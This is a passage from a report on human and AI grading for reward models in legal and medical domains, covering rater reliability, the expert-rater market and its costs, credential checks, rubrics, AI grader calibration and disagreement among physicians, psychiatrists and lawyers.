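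Lay raters also gave the three kinds of reply nearly equal scores for helpfulness: 2.87 out of 4 for the friend role, 2.78 for the therapist role and 2.73 for no role. Yet in the full set of replies, the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist replies. A reward model trained on those helpfulness scores would learn very little about whether endorsement is good or bad.

Adding lay raters is a poor remedy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, with an ICC of 0.08, about 46 people would have to rate each reply for their average to reach a reliability of 0.80, compared with ten for soothing. Even then, the average could differ from the trained raters' judgments.

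The expert side of the comparison is weak too. The two trained raters agreed with each other on endorsement at a kappa of 0.40, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.64. The lay average agreed with the trained raters' average about as well, at 0.41. Averaging inflates the lay figure, but two people from one counselling programme are a weak standard for deciding who is right. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. The study is good evidence that helpfulness ratings can miss a behaviour that matters to clinicians, but weaker evidence about how often lay people misjudge it.

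A gap between lay and expert ratings affects the finished model only if it changes which answers the reward model prefers. To measure this effect, a developer can collect lay and expert labels for the same pairs of answers, train a reward model on each set from the same starting model, and test both on new pairs judged by other experts. If the two datasets used different prompts, the prompts could explain any gap. One lawyer's comparison costs as much as dozens from the crowd, so the fairest version of the test gives both groups equal budgets rather than equal numbers of labels.

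### Why qualified raters are scarce

A suitable expert must meet several requirements, and each one shrinks the pool. A lawyer needs the right licence, jurisdiction, language and field of practice. A project that covers family, employment and criminal law in ten jurisdictions needs 30 kinds of lawyer, or 90 lawyers if three of the right kind must judge each answer.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LegalRewardBench* to test how well reward models judge legal answers. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to tasks that range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments, and it mainly covers Chinese law. They explain that raters must understand both the language and the legal system, and that it is hard to find reliable raters for several jurisdictions at once.

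Doctors work within specialties, languages and national guidelines, although human bodies differ less between countries than laws do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge models' answers to 3,800 questions from German medical students' flashcards. They call the resulting dataset MedQADE. The physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, and a quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 40% of the hardest. Most of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the flashcards prepare students for a general medical examination.

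All ten physicians were also authors of the study. Academic projects can sometimes offer experts authorship instead of money, but a company that needs tens of thousands of ratings has to pay the experts.

### The market for expert raters in 2026

Platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake recruit professionals and sell their ratings, rubrics and sample answers to AI developers. Mercor began in 2023 by matching engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business after many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine.

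The business has grown quickly. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Mercor's claim that it paid experts about $2 million a day. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. That is about $133 per contractor per day, so for many of them the work is probably a sideline. At Handshake, which started as a job site for graduates, annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

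Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the highest advertised rates. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) adds an average for Mercor and notes that the top rates apply only to particular openings. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by a job board, compares median advertised rates across platforms.

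| Work | Dollars per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer, highest listing, October | 400 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance, best-paying platform, December | 300 | AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed matter physicist, highest listing, October | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer, highest listing, October | 120 | PYMNTS |
| Mercor average, October | 110 | EconoTimes |
| Law, medicine and finance, worst-paying platform, December | 24 | AITraining.jobs |

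The gap between $300 and $24 may partly reflect different jobs within one broad category. A buyer should still ask what a vendor pays its raters, because a platform paying $24 an hour is unlikely to attract many practising American lawyers.

The work is also unsteady, which can affect its quality. 凤凰网 describes a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later cancelled it. Mercor then offered her a job grading chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The induction began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. She had just lost one project without warning, so she worked until she had to sleep. One account cannot show how common this is, but tired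 raters who change projects at short notice have little chance to learn a rubric.

The growth of expert work has also made expert and lay pools harder to tell apart. According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the site where Chi and colleagues found their lay raters. A developer who wants lay opinion from Prolific should ask participants what they do for a living.

### How platforms check credentials and how the checks fail

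According to Fortune, applicants to Mercor fill in a form and take an interview with an AI system, with questions matched to their field, and staff then review the result. An applicant named Katya answered specific questions about her CV over her webcam, put to her by a male voice called Melvin. Her job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

Such checks can still let in the wrong people. Several sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had worked for the company, using stolen credentials to pass its identity checks. An official register will also confirm a stolen medical licence, because the licence itself is real.

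A developer wants to know who a candidate is, whether they hold the qualification, whether they can grade answers in the field, and whether they are doing the work themselves. A licence register helps only with checking the qualification. An interview gives some evidence of knowledge, but a fluent candidate may still grade carelessly. Neither check shows whether someone else is doing the work a month later, or whether the expert has begun pasting the tasks into a chatbot.

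The best additional check is probably a short paid grading test with planted errors that only someone in the specialty would catch. Repeating it unannounced during the project can reveal that someone else is grading in the expert's place or that the expert has stopped reading. The errors should be beyond dispute, so the test does not screen out careful experts who merely disagree with the researchers. The vendor should also attach each rater's field and jurisdiction to every rating, so the developer can later check, for example, whether tax lawyers graded criminal cases.

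### What expert ratings cost

The basic sum is simple:

cost = answer pairs × raters per pair × hours per comparison × hourly rate

Having three lawyers compare each of 10,000 pairs of legal answers would produce 30,000 comparisons. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours and cost $2 million at the advertised maximum rate of $400 an hour. That is about $67 per comparison, while Lambert puts an ordinary human comparison at a dollar or more.

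| Hourly rate | 10 minutes per comparison | 30 minutes per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | $550,000 | $1.65 million |
| $300 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $400 | $2 million | $6 million |

The time a lawyer gets for each task matters as much as the rate. Ten minutes may be enough for a short question about a notice period, but prompts for the drafting tasks in LegalRewardBench are more than four times as long as the benchmark's average prompt. A lawyer given ten minutes for such a task will skim it, and the developer will have paid expert rates for something close to a lay judgement. The figures also leave out the platform's margin, training and any ratings the developer discards.

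Developers have four main ways to spend less on experts. They can reuse what experts write, show experts only disputed answers, help lay raters do more, and use AI graders that experts have checked.

### Having experts write the criteria once

A lawyer who writes a rubric for a prompt can leave the grading of every later answer to an AI grader. Huang and colleagues built LegalRewardBench largely this way. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each task from a reference answer. About 30 models answered the tasks, and an AI grader scored the answers against the rubric, except where simple rules could score them. The researchers then chose pairs of answers with a clear gap in score and kept only those where a human rater agreed with the automatic preference.

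In a blind second check of 5% of the pairs, human raters agreed with each other, and with the automatic preference, about 80% of the time, which is respectable for legal work. But the method discards every pair on which the grader and the human checker differed, and expert judgement would have added most on those pairs. High accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on disputed cases.

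Rubrics save money only if the developer reuses them. Katya's tasks, which included a prompt, an ideal answer and a list of criteria, took several hours each. Even if a task took only two hours, a lawyer paid $400 an hour would cost $800 per prompt, as much as having three lawyers each compare four pairs of answers. If the developer has only one pair of answers per prompt, as in the 10,000-pair example, writing rubrics would cost $8 million, while having lawyers compare the answers would cost $2 million. If the model will produce hundreds of answers to each prompt during training, rubrics are much cheaper.

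To test whether a language model could also write the rubric, Huang and colleagues measured how often AI graders picked the better legal answer under different conditions.

| AI grader | No help | With a rubric it wrote itself | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
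| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.3% |

Rubrics that the graders wrote for themselves barely helped, and one grader did much worse with them. Huang and colleagues suspect that these rubrics focused on general virtues such as clarity and missed the legal issue. They did not test this explanation by giving the graders the human-written rubrics.

Reference answers helped every grader overall, but this result calls for caution because the human-written rubrics behind the benchmark's labels came partly from the same answers. A grader with the reference therefore had something close to the answer key. The benefit also depended on the task. On legal drafting, reference answers reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.6% to 65.3% and Kimi K2.5's from 71.8% to 66.5%. A good pleading can take many forms, and a grader may mark down one that differs from the reference.

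Developers can get more use out of expert-written material by training a reward model with it, though results so far are mixed. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 39,000 legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. One training method raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 79.0%, and another lowered it to 73.0%. Without this training, the model reached 82.3% when it was shown the reference answers. Because an AI grader supplied the training labels, the experiment did not test how well labels from lawyers would have worked.

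Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had more success with a narrower goal. They wanted reward models to prefer answers that stick to the supplied documents, and to prefer a refusal when the documents do not contain the answer. They started with only 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question they assembled six sets of passages, three with the passage that supports the answer and three without it. Four models answered each question with each set, which gave 2,400 answers. An AI grader labelled the answers for support, correctness and completeness, and a fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs.

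Training on these pairs together with general ones raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points on their test and by 16.2 points on questions about American housing law. The second gain is encouraging for anyone who lacks lawyers in several jurisdictions, but the skill that transferred was probably checking an answer against a document, which requires little knowledge of either legal system. AI graders also produced all the labels in the main test. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs when three other AI graders judged them, but different models can make the same legal errors.

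A better legal reward model seems to lead to better legal answers, though the gain may be modest. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models each pick the best of four answers from a small model. Their ranking on this task almost perfectly matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench. The best reward model raised the average score on two short legal tests from 51.0 to 54.3.

### Sending only disputed answers to experts

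MedQADE saved some physician work with a limited version of this. For 3,600 of its questions, two physicians judged each of the five answers, and a tenth physician stepped in only when they left at least one answer unsettled. The first two left 2,770 of the 18,000 answers (15%) unsettled, and the tenth physician's opinion resolved 92% of those.

If the lawyers in the example above split at the same rate, getting two opinions on every pair and a third only on the 15% where the first two disagree would cost $1.43 million instead of $2 million. The majority labels would be the same, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. But the developer would lose information about disagreement. On a question where lawyers divide 70 to 30, the first two will agree 58% of the time, and the record will show no dispute. A developer who wants to train on the spread of opinion should pay for the third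 vote on every pair.

Having lay raters or AI graders judge the pairs first saves much more. If they settle 80% of the pairs and three lawyers judge only the rest, the lawyers cost $400,000. This works only if the cases that the lay raters or AI graders don't understand can be identified in the first round, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Lay majorities overlooked many of the endorsements in Chi and colleagues' study, and answers that nobody flags in the first round are not sent to a lawyer.

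AI graders rarely abstain either. Philipp and colleagues gave nine of them the same option to abstain as the physicians, and seven used it on at most 0.51% of answers. Two of the strongest never used it.

Picking out the hard questions in advance is also difficult. The ten physicians agreed little about which questions were hard, with an alpha of 0.21. Their average ratings still tracked the model's accuracy, as Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 76% of the questions rated easiest and 47% of those rated hardest. But collecting ratings from several physicians uses up much of the time the developer hoped to save.

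A random audit is the obvious safeguard. If one lawyer rechecks 5% of the 8,000 pairs settled in the first round, the audit costs about $27,000 and gives a direct estimate of how many errors got through.

### Giving lay raters help from AI

Language models sometimes detect problems that lay raters miss. In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI graders' ratings of endorsement agreed with the trained raters' average at kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. An AI system could therefore flag a doubtful sentence for lay raters and explain the concern.

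Raters who see an AI grader's verdict may simply accept it. The developer would then be paying people to copy the grader, and their agreement with it would look like independent confirmation. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, review evidence that even doctors can defer too readily to AI. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

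The same review also cites analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though results varied widely between studies. All this evidence concerns professionals making diagnoses. Lay raters know less and have less to lose from a mistake, so they may well defer to AI more.

A developer can measure deference by planting some wrong hints and counting how many raters follow them. Giving raters material to check against is probably safer than giving them a verdict, because a lay rater with the statute's text or an expert's reference answer still has to make the comparison. Reference answers are not only for lay raters, since MedQADE's physicians also had one on screen.

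### Checking AI graders against an expert sample

The cheapest plan is to have an AI grader rate everything and experts check a sample. Lambert estimates that AI grading costs less than a cent per comparison, so grading 10,000 pairs would cost under $100 and leave almost the whole budget for the expert checks.

MedQADE offers some of the best evidence for this plan. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians judged, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. The strongest AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority. Other graders did worse, down to 0.327 for the small model Gemma 3 4B, so one grader's result does not apply to others. A majority vote of five graders was not measurably better than the best grader alone.

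The questions were flashcards with one missing phrase, which is very different from open-ended medical advice. Overall agreement also doesn't show how much the graders favoured their own answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them correct more often than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Most also favoured answers from other models in the same family. A developer who uses a model to grade its successors could therefore be rewarding them for resembling the grader.

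Bokov and colleagues used more realistic cases, having language models write second opinions on difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians, each of whom covered several related specialties, rated the opinions on 110 cases against eight criteria, including factual accuracy, management and safety. Under the rubric, an opinion that invented an important clinical fact scored zero for accuracy, however well it read.

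The researchers then used the physicians' scores to calibrate an AI grader. For each criterion, a search program tested short additions to the grader's instructions to find those that brought the grader's scores closest to the physicians' on 80 of the cases. The researchers used the other 30 cases to check the results. The calibrated grader then scored 3,040 reports on 190 new cases, far more than six physicians could have read.

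It is sensible to calibrate graders separately on each criterion, because a grader can be good at one and poor at another. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. In a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, more than 400 physicians rated real cases substantially differently from AI graders. Close agreement on flashcards is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will judge treatment plans.

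The expert sample has to be large enough to reveal such differences. If three lawyers each judge 300 pairs at $67 a comparison, the sample costs about $60,000. If the grader agrees with their majority on 85% of the pairs, that rate has a margin of error of about four points, which is adequate for one overall figure. The same precision in each of five fields of law would require 1,500 pairs and about $300,000. Part of the sample should come from recent or unusual cases, since high overall agreement can hide a grader's failures on such cases, as it did in LP-Eval. The developer should also repeat the check with fresh expert ratings whenever the grader changes or a new family of models produces the answers.

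## What to do when doctors or lawyers disagree with one another

Experts make a good standard for an AI grader only if they broadly agree with one another, and doctors often disagree even about patients they have examined. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite trials in which clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28. In another study they cite, the agreement rate for pathologists reading breast biopsies was 75% overall and 48% for borderline samples. Experts rating a chatbot's answer have even less information, because they see a short exchange and never meet the patient. People running a project with expert raters should therefore expect disagreement and find out why it occurs before they settle on a label.

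### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined expert disagreement in mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as a model supporting suicidal thoughts, reinforcing hallucinations or punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

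Three certified psychiatrists then spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. After that, they scored the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one. The table gives the single-rater, absolute-agreement ICC and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | A's average | B's average | C's average | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
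|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 12 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 11 |
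| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 10 |

An ICC below 0.40 usually counts as poor, and all eight are below 0.30. The last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula to each factor. With all the factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 11 such raters would give a reliability of 0.80. That number of raters is probably too low, because pooling counts the psychiatrists as agreeing when all three score one factor higher than another.

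Averaging ratings from eleven psychiatrists would give a fairly stable score, but that score might not reflect any one clinician's standard. For example, if psychiatrist A rates an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C rates it 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer and is mildly over-directive, but neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the answer.

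The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the topics where a bad answer could do the most harm. On answers about suicidal thoughts, each score was on average 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.46 points on answers about ADHD. By the same measure, two scores of 4 and one of 5 would average 0.44 points from their mean. The difference between the two topics is modest, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.26. Disagreement was slightly higher still on hallucinations, but each topic had only 36 answers, so the exact order is uncertain. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how firmly a model should direct someone in crisis.

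### Three clinical outlooks and one disputed factor

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided harm even if they did little to help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, and worried that raters cannot know how isolated a user is or what help is available.

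The raters' outlooks differed most on boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer states the model's limits and recommends professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better calibration cannot remove.

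The rubric's wording may also explain the disagreement. An answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. To score 4, it must clearly state the model's role and recommend professional care when warranted. An answer that refers the user to a doctor but has no reminder that it came from an AI fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half of the criterion mattered more. A developer could split the criterion into two yes-or-no questions, one about the reminder and one about the referral, and A and C would probably agree on both for most answers. They would still disagree about whether every answer needs a reminder, but the developer could settle that with a single policy.

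Two of the more striking statistics add little evidence that the psychiatrists had opposing philosophies. When A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. But a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, and the small positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists agreed slightly on how to rank the answers.

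### Limits of the psychiatrist study

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the individual. The researchers also chose the three for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, and three psychiatrists chosen at random might have agreed more. Each psychiatrist rated every answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same score again. They also judged single replies. A longer conversation might have settled some disagreements by revealing more about the user, though it could have started others.

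The scores were bunched near the top of several scales, which lowers the ICC much as a dominant label lowers kappa. If almost every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, the answers vary little, so small differences between raters make up most of the variation. Scores were typically half a point from the mean, which does not suggest serious disagreement among the psychiatrists. Adding some clearly dangerous answers would have shown whether they agree on those.

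The paper also contradicts itself about the direction of its harm scales, which affects how to read psychiatrist C's ratings. In their results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher harm scores as meaning more harm, and conclude that C considered the answers both the most dangerous and the least adequate. But the rubric in their appendix defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, and their methods section makes 5 the best score on every factor. The rubric is almost certainly the right guide, because the psychiatrists had it on screen as they worked. If higher scores meant more harm, C's average of 4.73 for severity would also mean that a typical answer was likely to cause death or irreversible harm. So C probably saw less potential for harm than either colleague while giving the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. Those ratings are consistent, since an answer can be harmless and yet inadequate as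 care.

Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. On boundaries, scores for GPT-5's answers differed from the mean by 0.92 points on average, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4's. A developer should therefore measure agreement again when the model changes.

Finally, Jafari and colleagues collected scores rather than the comparisons that reward models usually learn from. C's habit of giving a 2 would cancel out if C only had to say which of two answers was better, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain.

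### 186 physicians and yes-or-no criteria

In HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians see one answer and one criterion, and mark whether the answer meets the criterion. The criteria cover matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs an answer with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

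The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas assign the remaining 81.8% to the "case level" and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. Some physicians were stricter than others, but removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points.

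That figure overstates the disagreement. Their statistical model had no term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers, some of which meet a criterion while others fail it. The published numbers allow a rough separation. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians split:

variance within cases = 0.220 / 2 = 0.110

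The total variance is 0.181, with about 61% of it within cases and 39% between them. The criterion accounts for 15.8 of those 39 percentage points, which leaves about 23 for real differences between cases judged on the same criterion.

| Source of variation in the labels | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| How strict the physician is overall | 2% |
| Which criterion applies | 16% |
| Real differences between cases on the same criterion | 23% |
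| Physicians' reactions to particular cases, and slips | 59% |

The value in the last row is still large. It could reflect differences in medical judgement, careless reading or both, and we cannot tell which because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts could therefore come from individual experts being inconsistent.

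Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their 2.4%, the share of variation that comes from the raters, with an ICC of 0.43 from another study, in which clinicians used rating scales. But the ICC is the share that comes from the answers, so the comparable HealthBench figure is the 39% between cases, which is close to 43%. By this measure, physicians using yes-or-no criteria agreed about as well as the clinicians using scales, though the two studies covered different tasks.

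### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Some medical questions have no settled answer, while others lack a detail the user could easily have given, such as a child's age. Physicians had sorted some HealthBench prompts by this distinction in a separate exercise, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare how often physicians disagreed on each kind, across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split relative to no uncertainty (95% range) |
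|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because two physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and also agree on whether an answer admits it. But if a prompt omits the patient's age, one physician may imagine a toddler and the other a teenager, and they will grade the same advice differently. One of the psychiatrists described the same problem: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

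The result is encouraging, because a developer can add missing details far more easily than it can resolve a medical controversy. But it's only a correlation, since the study didn't add the missing details and have physicians judge the answers again. Physicians may have judged the vague prompts on more contentious criteria. They split on 30% of cases about asking for context, compared with 19% of cases about expressing uncertainty. The uncertainty categories also explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, so most splits would probably remain even with better prompts.

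The other explanations that Borgohain and Mariathas tested accounted for less of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Judging a case in one's own specialty made no measurable difference either, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length of criteria and answers explained only 1.2% of the variation.

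### Why individual raters matter in one study and not the other

Knowing that the rater was psychiatrist C was nearly enough to predict the score on the boundaries factor, while knowing which physician did the rating barely helped predict a HealthBench label. The format is probably a large part of the reason. A psychiatrist scoring "boundaries" from 1 to 5 has to decide what the word covers, how to weigh its parts and how good an answer must be to earn a 4. A rater who makes those choices differently from a colleague will score hundreds of answers consistently higher or lower than the colleague does. A narrow yes-or-no criterion, like those in HealthBench, leaves fewer choices to make.

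Other differences between the studies could also contribute. Three people picked for contrasting backgrounds are likely to differ more than the average pair among 186 physicians. Psychiatry may also leave more room for competing schools than much of general medicine does. And a yes-or-no label can hide differences in standards, because two physicians who would have scored an answer 3 and 5 may both mark the criterion as met. The cleanest test would have the same experts rate the same answers with both yes-or-no labels and numerical scores.

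Narrow criteria seem to reduce the influence of a rater's general strictness, but more than half of the variation in HealthBench labels still came from differences between physicians judging the same answer against the same criterion.

### When lawyers agree

Lawyers seem to agree more when the question is narrow and an authority, such as a court, has already answered it. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset LEGIT, for which a language model broke real Korean judgments down into the issues that the court had decided. Seven lawyers, in two groups, then checked whether models' answers mentioned each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. The two groups' total marks for each answer agreed at an alpha of 0.87.

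This is excellent agreement, but the lawyers were checking answers against a ruling rather than deciding the law themselves. Lee and colleagues had also removed cases that tended to depend on a judge's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering, where lawyers might have disagreed most. Half of the ten-point mark depended on whether the answer predicted the court's final order, so a single yes-or-no check could change a mark by five points. This spreads the marks widely, which tends to raise alpha.

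In *AIReg-Bench*, by Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), three legal experts from a team of six read each of 120 descriptions of fictional AI systems and rated from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with one article of the European Union's AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just under Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Marino and colleagues partly blame the newness of the law, which no court had interpreted and whose technical standards were unfinished.

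One of the six experts scored about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both because they did not want to exclude raters after seeing the results. This was sensible, since a strict reading of an untested law may turn out to be right. But for most of their analysis, they used the median of the three ratings as the label. One credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5, so its label became 5, which did not reflect the opinion of the expert who gave it a 1 that it very probably broke the law.

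Legal experts can disagree even when they have a model answer to grade against in place of a court's ruling. For *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and the professors' model answers. Three legal experts, all co-authors of the study, scored 50 answers by language models from 0 to 10 for how well they matched the professor's. Their scores correlated at 0.70, but their weighted kappa was only 0.49, and two experts differed by an average of 1.95 points. Kappa is lowered by differences in strictness, which correlation ignores, so the experts agreed more on which answers were better than on how many points each deserved.

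The two raters in LP-Eval gave mostly maximum marks. They disagreed most on whether a statement of law had an "object", meaning that it expressed a norm and not just a fact. Xu and colleagues suspect that the different types of legal norms confused the raters. The term needs a better definition.

| Dataset | What the experts judged | What they judged it against | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGIT | Yes or no on each issue | A court's ruling | Alpha 0.87 |
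| AIReg-Bench | Probability of compliance, 1 to 5 | A new law with no case law | Alpha 0.651 |
| LEXam | Overall score, 0 to 10 | A professor's model answer | Weighted kappa 0.49, correlation 0.70 |
| LP-Eval | Yes or no on three components, then marks from 1 to 3 | A detailed rubric | AC1 0.96 |

The statistics in the last column are not directly comparable, and each depends partly on the material chosen. AIReg-Bench, for instance, deliberately included both compliant and non-compliant systems, which makes agreement easier than on a set of similar answers. Still, the contrast between LEGIT and LEXam suggests that a known answer works best when experts check it piece by piece. The LEGIT lawyers also took less time, just under nine minutes per answer compared with about twelve for the LEXam experts.

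The direct evidence that narrow criteria help comes from AI graders. Lee and colleagues had ten of them score answers either issue by issue or with one mark from 0 to 10, and the graders' scores agreed more under the issue-by-issue method. In LP-Eval, the AI grader's agreement with the experts fell from above 0.90 to 0.85 when it gave only an overall mark instead of following the rubric step by step. Narrow criteria may well help human experts too, but neither study had them grade both ways.

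### Testing an AI grader against experts who disagree

If experts differ by two points out of ten, an AI grader can look as good as an expert without being right about the disputed answers. Fan and colleagues combined three AI graders by taking the lowest of their scores. They then left out one expert at a time and checked whether the AI score or that expert's score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The AI score was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the combined grader can replace experts for grading these questions.

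The test favours graders whose scores are near the middle, because an extreme score is risky when the target is an average. A grader that gave every answer 3 points without reading it would have matched or beaten the left-out expert about 51% of the time. The AI graders did clearly better, so their scores reflected real differences between the answers. But the researchers chose the combination after trying several on the same 50 answers, which probably makes its result look better than it should. The AI graders also tended to differ most from the experts on answers where the experts disagreed with one another. A developer should therefore report a grader's accuracy separately for agreed and disputed answers, because a good overall result may come mainly from the agreed ones.

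### Choosing a response

Before hiring more experts, a developer can take the cheapest step, which is to give the existing ones any missing context, such as the patient's age and medical history or the tenant's location and the date of the notice, and see whether they still disagree. Real users leave details out, however, so some prompts should stay vague if the finished model will face vague questions. For those prompts, the experts should judge separately whether the answer asks for the details it needs.

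Remaining disagreements may come from a criterion that covers two things, as the boundaries factor did. Developers can fix this by dividing the criterion into questions that each cover one thing. This takes expert time at the start and can go too far. LEGIT's high agreement came partly from leaving out cases that depend on discretion, and a rubric made only of checkable points may also leave out what distinguishes good advice. To guard against this, developers can also ask experts for an overall preference on a sample of answers. If experts often prefer the answer that scored lower on the rubric, the rubric is missing something important.

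In adjudication, experts discuss a disputed answer until they agree on a label, or a senior colleague decides. It works well when one expert has overlooked something the others can point to, such as a drug interaction or a repealed statute. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already calibrated and who held standards that no further fact could prove right or wrong. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers also warn that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. These are good reasons not to force a verdict on how cautious a model should be, but weaker reasons to avoid discussion altogether, because talking through a few answers might have exposed the problem with the boundaries rubric.

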